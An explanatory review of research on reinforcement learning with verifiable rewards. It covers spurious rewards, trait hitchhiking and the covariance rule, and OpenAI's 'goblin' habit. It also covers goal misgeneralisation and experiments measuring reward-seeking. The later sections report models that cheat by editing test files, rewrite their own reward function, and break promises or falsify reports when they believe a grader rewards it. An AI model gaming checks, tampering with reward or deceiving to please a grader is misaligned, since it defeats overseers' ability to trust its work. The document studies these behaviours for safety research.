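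Two models with the same score can have different reachability. OLMo-2 checkpoints saved after 462 billion and 839 billion tokens of pre-training both scored 3.5% on the arithmetic problems. After training with correct rewards, they averaged 5.3% and 31.1% over four runs, gains of about 1.8 and 27.6 points. Their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%, but the definition uses the mean. Random rewards helped neither checkpoint, and both averaged 3.0% afterwards.

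The matching 3.5% scores count only each model's single most likely answer. GRPO learns from sampled answers, and the later checkpoint may already have produced more correct ones when sampled. Comparing the models' pass@k before training would test this.

Across OLMo-2's training, the researchers identify three stages:

| Stage | Example checkpoint | Starting score | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
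| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dormant | 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Receptive | End of pre-training | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Autodidactic (self-taught) | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 85.9 | 26.8 |

The stages come at different times for different tasks. After 462 billion tokens, correct rewards raised accuracy from 3% to about 97% on questions about invented people and cities, but hardly helped with arithmetic.

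The runs show a less steady ability than "autodidactic" suggests. The mean gain of 26.8 points came from four runs that ended between 59% and 77.5%, while the other four ended between 2.5% and 17.5%. Across all 12 mid-training checkpoints, the mean gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 at only three. Of 96 random-reward runs, 35 reached 50% at some point, but only 15 finished at or above it. All 15 fell below 50% when the scorer required the answer on a separate line, as the prompt specified, and 11 of them fell to zero. These models were giving more correct numbers, but not in the requested format.

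Reporting the best of eight runs also adds information about which answers are right, because the researchers need the correct answers to pick that run. The coin-flip rewards contain no such information. The choice adds at most three bits, but that is enough to separate a very good run from seven poor ones.

The prompts matter as well. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the word problems with random tokens and trained a late mid-training checkpoint with random rewards. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, 4 of 32 runs improved by more than 10 points and 12 dropped by more than 10, while the average score fell from 20.5% to 17.5%. Without the instruction, no run changed by more than 10 points. The two sets of prompts also used different random tokens, so the instruction may not be the only cause.

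### Changing the odds before training

Other researchers changed how likely a model was to produce the target behaviour before reinforcement learning began. Clay and colleagues (August 2026) rewarded models for writing a particular film quotation. They first fine-tuned some copies to produce the quotation more often and others to avoid it, then rewarded only complete matches:

| Model | Probability before | Probability after |
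| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, taught the quotation | 42.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, unmodified | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-7B, unmodified | 3.5% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2-7B, trained to avoid it | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, unmodified | 0.5% | 10% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, unmodified | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The researchers changed the starting probability within a single model, so the comparison is good evidence that the starting probability matters. An all-or-nothing reward can make a rare behaviour common, but it can't reinforce one that the model never samples.

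Partial credit can help with rare behaviours. A reward for coming closer to the quotation raised Qwen3-1.7B from about 0.5% to nearly 50%. Clay and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem, which it initially solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the final answer raised this to 10.2%. A reward that also gave credit for five steps of the solution raised it to 92.2%.

They conclude that a sufficiently detailed and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the original model would almost never produce. The AIME result doesn't support so strong a claim, because at a success rate of 3.9%, the untrained model would solve the problem at least once in 128 attempts about 99% of the time. The copy they had trained to avoid the answer started at 0% and stayed there even with partial credit, though it learned some of the steps. The detailed reward also contained part of the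 solution, and the researchers tested the model on the same problem they used for training.

Clay and colleagues also varied the prompts used with random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when it trained on 100 mathematics prompts, but with 10,000 ordinary chat prompts it barely improved on MATH and got worse on another mathematics test. When OLMo 3 trained on mathematics prompts, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 86% to about 32%, while its general knowledge barely declined. With a broad mixture of prompts, all its test scores collapsed. The two sets of prompts differed in number as well as variety, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

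### New abilities or better odds?

Yue and colleagues (2025) asked whether RLVR lets a model solve more problems or only makes it more reliable on those it could already solve. They compared pass@k before and after RLVR. The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models caught up as k increased and could solve a wider range of problems. They took this as a sign that RLVR mostly raises the frequency of solutions the model could already produce.

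Suppose that before training, a model solves 60 of 100 problems half the time and the other 40 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 30.8%, but its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training makes it solve 70 problems every time and the other 30 never, pass@1 rises to 70% and pass@256 falls to 70%. Zhu and colleagues' GRPO results on MATH show a much milder version of this pattern, with pass@1 rising by 13 points and pass@256 falling by about one.

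Large values of k can make an untrained model look more capable than it is. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 23% chance of getting a given question right at least once in 256 attempts. A correct final answer among hundreds of attempts is therefore weak evidence that the model can solve the problem, unless the reasoning is also sound. Mao and colleagues add that a limited number of samples doesn't reveal everything a model could learn with further training.

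Prakash and Buvanesh's model never solved the hard graph puzzles until they added easier ones to its training. This is stronger evidence of new ability than Clay and colleagues' AIME problem.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so training can't create an answer that was strictly impossible before. In the lock with 20 binary choices, each correct choice was common before training, but the complete solution was so rare that the agent could not in practice open the lock. Someone could say that training made the agent more likely to take steps it already took, or that it gave the agent a new ability to complete the task.

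In most RLVR, a model trains on problems it sometimes solves and earns rewards only for final answers. For this kind of training, the evidence favours Yue and colleagues' view that the reward brings out skills the model already had. It doesn't support a general limit on reinforcement learning, because easier tasks or partial credit can help a model reach solutions it would otherwise almost never sample.

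### Controls for a claim that a model learned from reward

A higher score after training isn't enough to show that the model learned from the content of the reward. Researchers can test the main alternatives with a few controls:

- Give the untrained model a good prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat worked examples or a request for step-by-step reasoning, which need no training. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues report that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as random rewards did.
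- Train with random rewards and with rewards for format alone, using the same prompts, number of steps and number of seeds. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, correct rewards beat random ones by 7.7 points, so most of the 29.1-point gain didn't require information about which answers were right.
- Repeat the experiment on another model family. Shao and colleagues tried two published methods that need few or no correct answers, and both worked well on Qwen models but often failed on others.
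- Test on newly written or generated problems, and change the wording as well as the numbers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped using code when researchers retold familiar problems as different stories.
- Score the model before and after training with both a strict and a lenient rule for finding the answer. Otherwise, learning to stop after one answer can look like learning arithmetic.
- To claim a new ability, sample the untrained model many times on the same problems and check the reasoning in any correct answers. If it fails in thousands of attempts at a problem that the trained model solves regularly, the trained model has gained an ability that the untrained one lacked for practical purposes.

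## Which behaviours does a reward signal make more common?

Training a model on reward can change more than its accuracy. The model may also give longer answers, agree with the user more often or start to overuse a particular word. Researchers call a measurable property of this kind a *trait*. A trait can become more common even if nobody meant to reward it, and a short calculation shows when this happens.

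### The covariance rule

Suppose a model has a fixed set of possible responses. Let s be 1 for a response with the trait and 0 for a response without it, so that the average of s is T, the share of responses with the trait. An update multiplies the probability of each response by a weight ω. The weights average 1, because the probabilities must still sum to 1 afterwards. The trait's new share is the average of ωs, so the share changes by

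ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] = E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

The *covariance* of two quantities is positive when they tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low.

To bring in reward, suppose the update multiplies each probability by e^(ηr), where r is the response's reward and η the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. For small steps, ω is about 1 + η(r − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward. Then

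ΔT ≈ η Cov(r, s) = η T(1 − T)(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ is the average reward of responses with the trait and r₀ the average reward of the rest.

For example, suppose 10% of responses have the trait and earn 0.6 on average, while the rest average 0.5. With η = 1, the change is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009, so one update raises the share from 10% to about 10.9%. If every response with the trait earns exactly 0.6 and every other response exactly 0.5, the gap stays at 0.1, and each update multiplies the odds (the share with the trait divided by the share without it) by e^0.1. After 20 updates, the odds rise from 1/9 to e²/9, or about 0.82, and 45% of responses have the trait. Average reward rises only from 0.51 to 0.545, which the noise in a reward curve could easily hide.

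That result depends heavily on the gap in average reward persisting. Suppose instead that the grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that 60% of responses with the trait are right, compared with 50% of the others. The average rewards are still 0.6 and 0.5, but all right answers earn the same reward, with or without the trait, so the gap closes as wrong answers disappear. The trait levels off at its share among right answers, which is 0.06/0.51, or 11.8%.

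| Updates | 0 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share, if the trait itself earns an extra 0.1 | 10% | 10.9% | 23% | 45% | 86% |
| Share, if the trait only accompanies right answers | 10% | 10.8% | 11.8% | 11.8% | 11.8% |

The two cases are almost impossible to tell apart after one update, so measuring the reward gap at the start of training can predict which way a trait will move, but not how far.

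### Where the rule falls short

The calculation assumes that each response's probability depends only on its own reward. A network uses the same parameters for all responses, so rewarding one also changes the probability of others, including answers to prompts that never appeared in training. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes how OpenAI added a little training for traits such as truthfulness to its usual reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on tests of reward hacking and deception.

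Behaviours rewarded in training don't transfer to every situation. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of which taught it to cheat. The model went on to cheat in other graded tasks, but in situations without a grader it behaved no worse than the ordinary version. So even if we measure precisely how common a trait becomes in training, we can't infer from that alone where else it will appear.

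The rule also ignores sampling. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that exploration determines which behaviours the reward function evaluates. A rare trait is missing from most groups of responses. As it spreads, more groups contain responses both with and without it, so training compares the two more often.

GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model makes jokes in every answer to an easy question and in no answer to a hard one. Jokes then correlate with high reward across the batch, but neither question has answers both with and without jokes, so GRPO's comparisons don't favour jokes. An auditor who pooled all the prompts would find a large covariance between jokes and reward and wrongly conclude that training was encouraging jokes.

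How widely a trait applies can matter more than how common it is at first. In Redwood Research's behavioral selection model, training selects a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that causes its selection, though the pattern's initial likelihood also matters. *Physics of RL* builds a mathematical toy model on this idea, in which a rare but general trait, such as reasoning about reward, can become dominant if training is diverse enough. By the covariance rule, if updates transferred perfectly between 50 tasks, a habit with a reward advantage of 0.1 would go from 0.1% of responses to about 96% after 100 updates, two on each task. A trick with the same advantage on only one task would benefit from two of those updates and go from 10% to 12%. Real updates transfer imperfectly, so we can't use the toy model to work out how diverse training would have to be.

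### Measuring what training selects

In December 2026, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced *Trait Selection Decomposition* (TSD), a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes the framework and reports empirical checks across reinforcement learning pipelines and models. Discussion of how the rates of traits change currently relies mostly on qualitative arguments, and the researchers want to give people common measurements for testing these arguments. They also hope that developers who know which pressure produces a misaligned trait can intervene at its source.

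*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026), from the month before, develops the covariance rule. It uses *hitchhiking* to mean the spread or decline of a trait that the reward doesn't explicitly target. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer compare this to an experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959. He bred foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

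Their formula is the *Price equation*, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

Biologists call the covariance *selection*. The other term, *transmission*, covers the change in the same response's trait score, Δs. For a trait of the text, this change is zero, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. For a measurement inside the network, it may be nonzero, since an update can change the network's internal activity on the same text. Researchers linked this equation to learning before language models were trained. *Behavioral selection in structured populations* (Borgstede, 2024) extends a framework that uses a version of the equation to combine reinforcement learning with natural selection.

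Soubki and colleagues measure ω directly by taking a response from the model before an update and dividing its probability after the update by its probability before. With ω measured this way, the equation holds whatever caused the update. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B came to use Python more often under coin-flip rewards, and Cov(ω, s) was positive for that trait even though Cov(r, s) averaged zero.

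In their clearest experiment, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions with four answer options. Each prompt included a hint such as "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied how often the hints were right and kept the questions the same. After training, they gave the model 512 questions with wrong hints and measured how often its answer changed to match when they changed the hint. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. The rate stayed near zero for models trained with no hints, or with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time (25% is no better than guessing).

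The researchers changed little besides the accuracy of the hints, so this is good evidence that the trait spread because of its link to reward. It also shows why the covariance rule can't be applied one prompt at a time. On a training question with a wrong hint, following the hint earned 0, so reward on that question favoured ignoring it. But the model had to answer with a single letter, without working, and presumably couldn't tell wrong hints from right ones, so it learned one habit for all of them. However, copying a correct hint earns reward, so this trait is more directly connected to reward than floppy ears are to tameness.

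The sum of the measured covariances was within 0.033 of the actual change in hint-following, on a scale where 1 means following every hint. In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 features inside a 2-billion-parameter model as it trained on school-level word problems. They trained only the layers after the one they measured, which made the transmission term zero. Their estimates of the change at each update correlated with the observed changes at 0.98, with a slope of 1.02. Features that correlated with reward at the start generally became more active, but they levelled off after three to five updates while accuracy kept improving.

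This close fit is unsurprising because the equation is true by definition. The experiments mainly test whether the researchers drew enough samples to estimate it. They also needed the model from after each update to compute ω, so Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for past changes, not as a forecast.

They suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward of any response with an unwanted trait. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.1 would close the gap and a larger one would reverse it. But a penalty introduced late in training may have little effect. Once 99% of responses have the trait, every response has it in about 92% of groups of eight. Each response in such a group receives the same penalty, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward.

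### How goblins got into ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced one habit of its models to a reward. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly familiar with them. Researchers checked for verbal tics and found that its use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. This before-and-after comparison links the rise to the new model, but it doesn't show which of the many differences between the models caused it.

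The habit was stronger in GPT-5.4, and this time the researchers checked where the words appeared. "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". That means the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average other response.

OpenAI now knew where to look, but it had found only a correlation. The Nerdy setting gave the model a prompt that asked for playful language, which might have led it to mention creatures without any special training. People who chose the setting might also have talked more about fantasy games. In mid-March, OpenAI retired the setting, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The drop is fair evidence that the prompt had been bringing out the habit, but it doesn't explain how the model acquired it.

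OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. Among the rewards, the one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It tended to score responses with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked.

If the total reward is a sum of several scores, its covariance with a trait is the sum of the scores' covariances with that trait. Under the covariance rule, it therefore makes sense to check the scores one by one. Suppose responses with a creature word earn 0.12 more from a style score and 0.02 less from an accuracy score. They then earn 0.10 more overall, and the style score is responsible for the difference.

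Comparing responses to the same task rules out that creature words simply appear on easier tasks. It doesn't rule out hitchhiking, because a response that mentions a goblin may also be funnier, and the humour may have raised the reward. The 76.2% figure also doesn't show how large the gap was. To test whether the word itself raised the reward, OpenAI could have replaced "goblin" with "bug" in the same responses and scored them again, much as Michaud and colleagues tested a reward network with edited images. A higher score for the goblin version would show that the word caused part of the reward. Showing that the reward caused the habit would still require a training experiment.

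### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to responses with the Nerdy setting, but a third of the creature words appeared in responses without that setting. The researchers therefore tracked how often these words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

Transfer through shared parameters could produce this pattern. If training raises the logit for "goblin" by the same amount in every context, it multiplies all small probabilities by about the same factor. Raising the logit by 1.1 would take the word from 1% to about 3% in one context and from 0.01% to 0.03% in another. But something else that affected both conditions, such as a different reward or shared training data, could also have raised the two rates together. OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training.

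OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Developers often reuse a model's responses in *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains a model to imitate examples. Once reward has made a word more common, more of the examples contain it, and training on them makes the word even more common without any further reward. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy setting, but it used the words even more than GPT-5.4 did.

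These findings show that the loop could have operated, but not how much it contributed. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the old reward may also have affected the model directly.

The search also found the tic words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Related traits can spread together when one model learns from another's outputs. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), student models learned from teachers that favoured red, crimson, scarlet or vermilion, and in some cases a related colour eventually became more dominant in the student than the teacher's favoured colour. The experiment tested colours and imitation, so it only hints at what happens with creatures and reward, but it is a reason to search for more than one word.

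### The fix and the missing experiment

OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered training data that contained them. For GPT-5.5, which was already well into training, it added an instruction in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. An instruction like this suppresses the habit in one product but doesn't change the model's parameters.

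Filtering may not be enough. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits that Google's Gemini picked up in supervised fine-tuning, including blackmail in a highly contrived test and confusion about the date. They traced both mostly to the teacher model that had written the examples. For certain small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the responses removed the trait, but dropping the prompts didn't. One of their hypotheses is that filters miss mild versions of a trait. A filter can find the word "goblin" much more easily than a tendency towards blackmail, but it could still leave behind the whimsical style that produces the word.

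OpenAI's explanation is probably right. The suspected reward favoured words like "goblin", it applied in the setting where they were most common, and they became more frequent as training went on. But OpenAI doesn't report a training run that differed only in that reward. It also changed the reward and the data together, so if a later model stopped using those words, we couldn't tell which change had worked.

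A controlled test would start from a copy of the model saved before the habit grew. Researchers would train it further in separate runs with and without the Nerdy reward, using the same prompts and several random seeds, and would keep the outputs of both out of the fine-tuning data. If the creature words spread only in the runs with the reward, the reward caused the spread. Testing without the Nerdy prompt would show how much of it transferred. To measure the feedback loop, researchers could then fine-tune fresh copies of the original model on outputs from each kind of run. None of these copies would have received the reward, so any extra goblins in the copies trained on outputs from the rewarded runs would have come from imitation.

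## Does a trained agent pursue reward itself?

A model may overuse the word "goblin" because training rewarded it, without having any representation of the reward. Another model may use the word because it has inferred that its grader gives higher scores for mentioning goblins. As long as the grader's scoring stays the same, both models write the same sentences. To tell them apart, researchers need a situation in which the two explanations predict different behaviour.

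### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

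In training, an agent that sought the coin would have behaved the same as one that ran right. If an observer starts out considering the two aims equally likely, even a million successful training runs would leave the odds at 1 to 1, because every run fits both aims. Now suppose the agent runs past a coin halfway along a level. If a coin-seeking agent would do this 5% of the time and a right-running agent 90% of the time, that one run changes the odds to 18 to 1 in favour of running right.

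Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but earns little reward, because it appears to pursue something other than what the reward function rewards. Their formal definition compares how well two mixtures of policies explain the agent's behaviour. The policies in the first mixture each pursue some reward function, while those in the second pursue nothing in particular. The goal has misgeneralised if reward is low and the first mixture makes the behaviour more probable on average than the second does. The result therefore depends on which goals and policies the observer includes and how much weight each one gets.

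Success rates can be misleading, because an agent that ignores the coin still gets it when it lies in the agent's path. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that an ordinary trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a program that chose randomly among moves to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better because of its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

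Even "run right" is only a hypothesis, since the agent might have been heading for the wall where the coin always lay. Langosco and colleagues tested this and found that running right explained the policy's behaviour better. But the agent's value network, which learns alongside the policy to predict return, had learned a different substitute for the coin, associating reward with a location.

In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The reward function didn't specify which choice was right, and the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. In a third game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which required a key, and keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although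 this only delayed its reward.

More varied training can remove a false goal. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. An agent in a maze needed more variation. After learning that cheese was always in the top right corner, it kept relying on location until the cheese's position varied over quite a large area.

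### Turner's argument and the reply from selection

The CoinRun agent shows that an agent trained on a reward may not pursue what the reward function rewards. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued more broadly against the assumption that a capable enough agent will come to value reward for its own sake.

Turner's argument is about which computations an update strengthens. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the robot's network is processing the rubbish and the bin, so the update strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and pick it up. Later the robot may learn that the button causes the updates. It could then press the button itself, but its training has never strengthened a tendency to seek updates. He adds that a robot whose goal is to tidy up would have a reason not to press the button, because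 doing so would train it to press buttons instead.

Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest return, but they assume that the agent explores everything. Turner points out that if these theorems applied to people, everyone would inevitably become addicted to a sufficiently rewarding drug, even one found only on the other side of the world. But people can decline to try the drug, and a real agent may likewise never press its own reward button.

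Turner argues that selecting for reward equally selects for whatever accompanies it, so the fact that training favours policies that earn reward doesn't show that it favours policies that seek reward. In CoinRun, training favoured reaching the coin and running right exactly as much as earning 10 points. Similarly, evolution selected for leaving descendants, yet most people care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

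*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the selection argument that is harder to answer. An agent that works out what the grader rewards and supplies it can succeed under almost any reward function, whereas a habit like running right works in one game. Varied training therefore favors reward-seeking over narrow tricks, as it does other general habits.

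They also point out that varying the training tasks, the usual remedy, may fail. When the coin was moved, running right earned less reward, so training removed that behaviour. A policy that correctly predicts what the grader will reward loses no reward when the tasks become more varied, so training cannot penalise it. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that a broad range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, but he doubted whether an agent would have such thoughts in the first place.

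### What Turner withdrew

By 2025 Turner had given up one of his arguments, that reward could become an agent's main goal only if the agent started seeking it early in training, when it knew nothing about reward. The argument is plausible for a network that has only seen a game screen, but a language model has read about rewards, graders and reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward. It may already produce thoughts such as "the grader will probably check this", and training can strengthen them like any others. Turner also suggests that models may pick up from their reading the stereotype that clever AI systems always want reward, and then act it out. He now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022.

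He still maintains that reward isn't a trained agent's goal by definition, and that realistic reward functions don't represent goals. He also still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a *reward optimiser*, an agent that reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. For him to count the prediction as wrong, a model would have to meet three conditions:

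- It makes that choice more than 70% of the time across varied tasks.
- The tendency comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, and not from instructions or examples of reward-maximising behaviour.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by changing the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns rewards.

By this standard, a model that writes the expected answers to unit tests directly into its code isn't a reward optimiser. Turner calls this specification gaming because the model hasn't altered the scoring.

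He cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) as evidence. In that paper, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on increasingly serious ways of gaming its tasks, then gave it the chance to rewrite its own reward function, which it did in well under 1% of trials. This is good evidence against a strong general tendency to tamper with reward, but much weaker evidence about whether a model would leave the grader alone and do whatever it expects the grader to score highly.

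Turner acknowledges that he knew of no experiment on this second kind of model, and that reading a model's reasoning wouldn't settle the matter. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AI systems talk in the texts it was trained on. It may also be pursuing reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

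### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, published a way to test for *reward-seeking* without relying on the model's own account. They define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Changing those beliefs should therefore change how a reward-seeking model behaves.

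Simply telling the model in a prompt what the grader wants doesn't work well. The model may not believe the claim, or may recognise the set-up as a test. In one example, a model reasoned that it should side with users *because* graders would reward that. A reward-seeking model would then look loyal to its users. The researchers instead changed the beliefs by fine-tuning the model on invented documents:

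1. Pick a harmless choice that comes up often in programming, such as whether to build a list with a compact expression called a *list comprehension* or with a for-loop.
2. Pick an authority to set against the grader. The researchers used the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law.
3. Have a language model write thousands of articles, memos and style guides that present the preferences of both authorities as fact. In one set, the grader rewards comprehensions and the leadership wants loops. In the other set, the preferences are reversed.
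4. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
5. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they use comprehensions.

The documents describe only what the authorities prefer and never how an AI system responds, so the model has no behaviour to copy. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers define the result as

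grader gap = rate(grader wants comprehensions, other wants loops) − rate(grader wants loops, other wants comprehensions)

where each rate is the share of answers that use comprehensions. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 points, and one that always follows the other authority has a gap of −100. A gap of 0 could mean that the model ignores both or that they influence it equally.

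The second authority is necessary because models infer one party's preferences from another's. In early trials, the researchers gave a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership documents in which the only preference came from EU law. The model inferred that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and changed its code. Similarly, a model that learned only that graders like comprehensions might use them because it assumed that users like them too. Giving graders and users opposite preferences rules this out.

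To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the user, the grader or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly showed whom each copy had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to the training, since the original model already favoured the grader and this copy had learned its role least well. They may be right, but the method still hasn't fully passed the check. All three copies also learned whom to please from a fairly small set of examples, and a preference learned this way may be easier to detect than one that develops over a long training run.

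### The o3 checkpoints and the models trained to cheat

The researchers then tested four checkpoints from a training run for OpenAI's o3. This run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities and came before any safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and tested the copies on 14 sets of tasks.

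On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever authority opposed the grader. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against the leadership, or either of them against EU law. This is the best evidence that training increased the grader's influence in particular, because the other gaps should also have grown if later checkpoints had only become better at absorbing documents. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises, but mixed on longer programming exercises and on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma.

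Few people would mind if a model changed its quotation marks to suit a grader, so the researchers also tested honesty. In the *Broken Promises* test, a supervisor makes the model promise never to use a certain file-editing tool that the model needs to complete its task. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set said that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership demands finishing the task at all costs.

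| Checkpoint | Breaks its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Breaks its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early o3 | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late o3 | 87% | 9% | 78 |

For comparisons like this, the paper mostly uses *log-odds*, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), because a percentage near 0 or 100 has little room to move. In log-odds, the gaps are about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one, so the choice of scale doesn't explain the difference.

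The late checkpoint already broke its promise at about the same rate before it saw any documents, so the 87% should not be read as the effect of telling a model that its grader rewards broken promises. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, even though the same documents said that the leadership wanted the task finished. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below where it started. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty makes any model more honest, regardless of who the text says favours it. The gap between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate.

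A second test, in which the model could avoid a penalty by falsifying reports, also found a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large gap for the late one. Both tests closely resemble the situations in the documents. They show that a model can make its honesty depend on what it thinks the grader wants, but they don't measure how often it does so in ordinary work.

The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained with RLVR on programming tasks. Both had learned to cheat by editing the files that contained the tests. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average grader gap for list comprehensions from 33 to 86 points. In Kimi K2.5, an open model from another developer, the gap rose from 2 to 15. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat more readily. The documents said nothing about editing test files, so gpt-oss-120b,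 at least, had learned something more general than that one way of cheating. However, the researchers compared each cheating model only with its original. Comparing it with a model trained for equally long on tests it couldn't edit would show whether the cheating caused the increase or reinforcement learning on code would have done so anyway.

The o3 results come from a single training run and from checkpoints that OpenAI never released. They don't show how large the gap was in the finished model. A small gap is also hard to interpret, because fine-tuned models could often repeat the invented facts when asked, yet failed to recall them while working. It may mean only that the model didn't recall what the documents said.

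### As an end or as a means

These results don't meet Turner's conditions for a reward optimiser. When the late o3 checkpoint broke its promise, it both completed the task and satisfied the grader, so it never had to choose between the task and the reward. Another example from the same training run comes closer to meeting the conditions. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The late checkpoint answered 4, which fit the grader's rule but not the user's request. However, the researchers picked this example as an illustration, and the model did not try to influence the grader.

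The results also fit Turner's revised account of how reward-seeking could begin. The model had read about graders before reinforcement learning started, and training rewarded it for acting on that knowledge. But the results count against a stronger claim that some readers took from his 2022 argument, that reinforcement learning leaves a model indifferent to how people score it.

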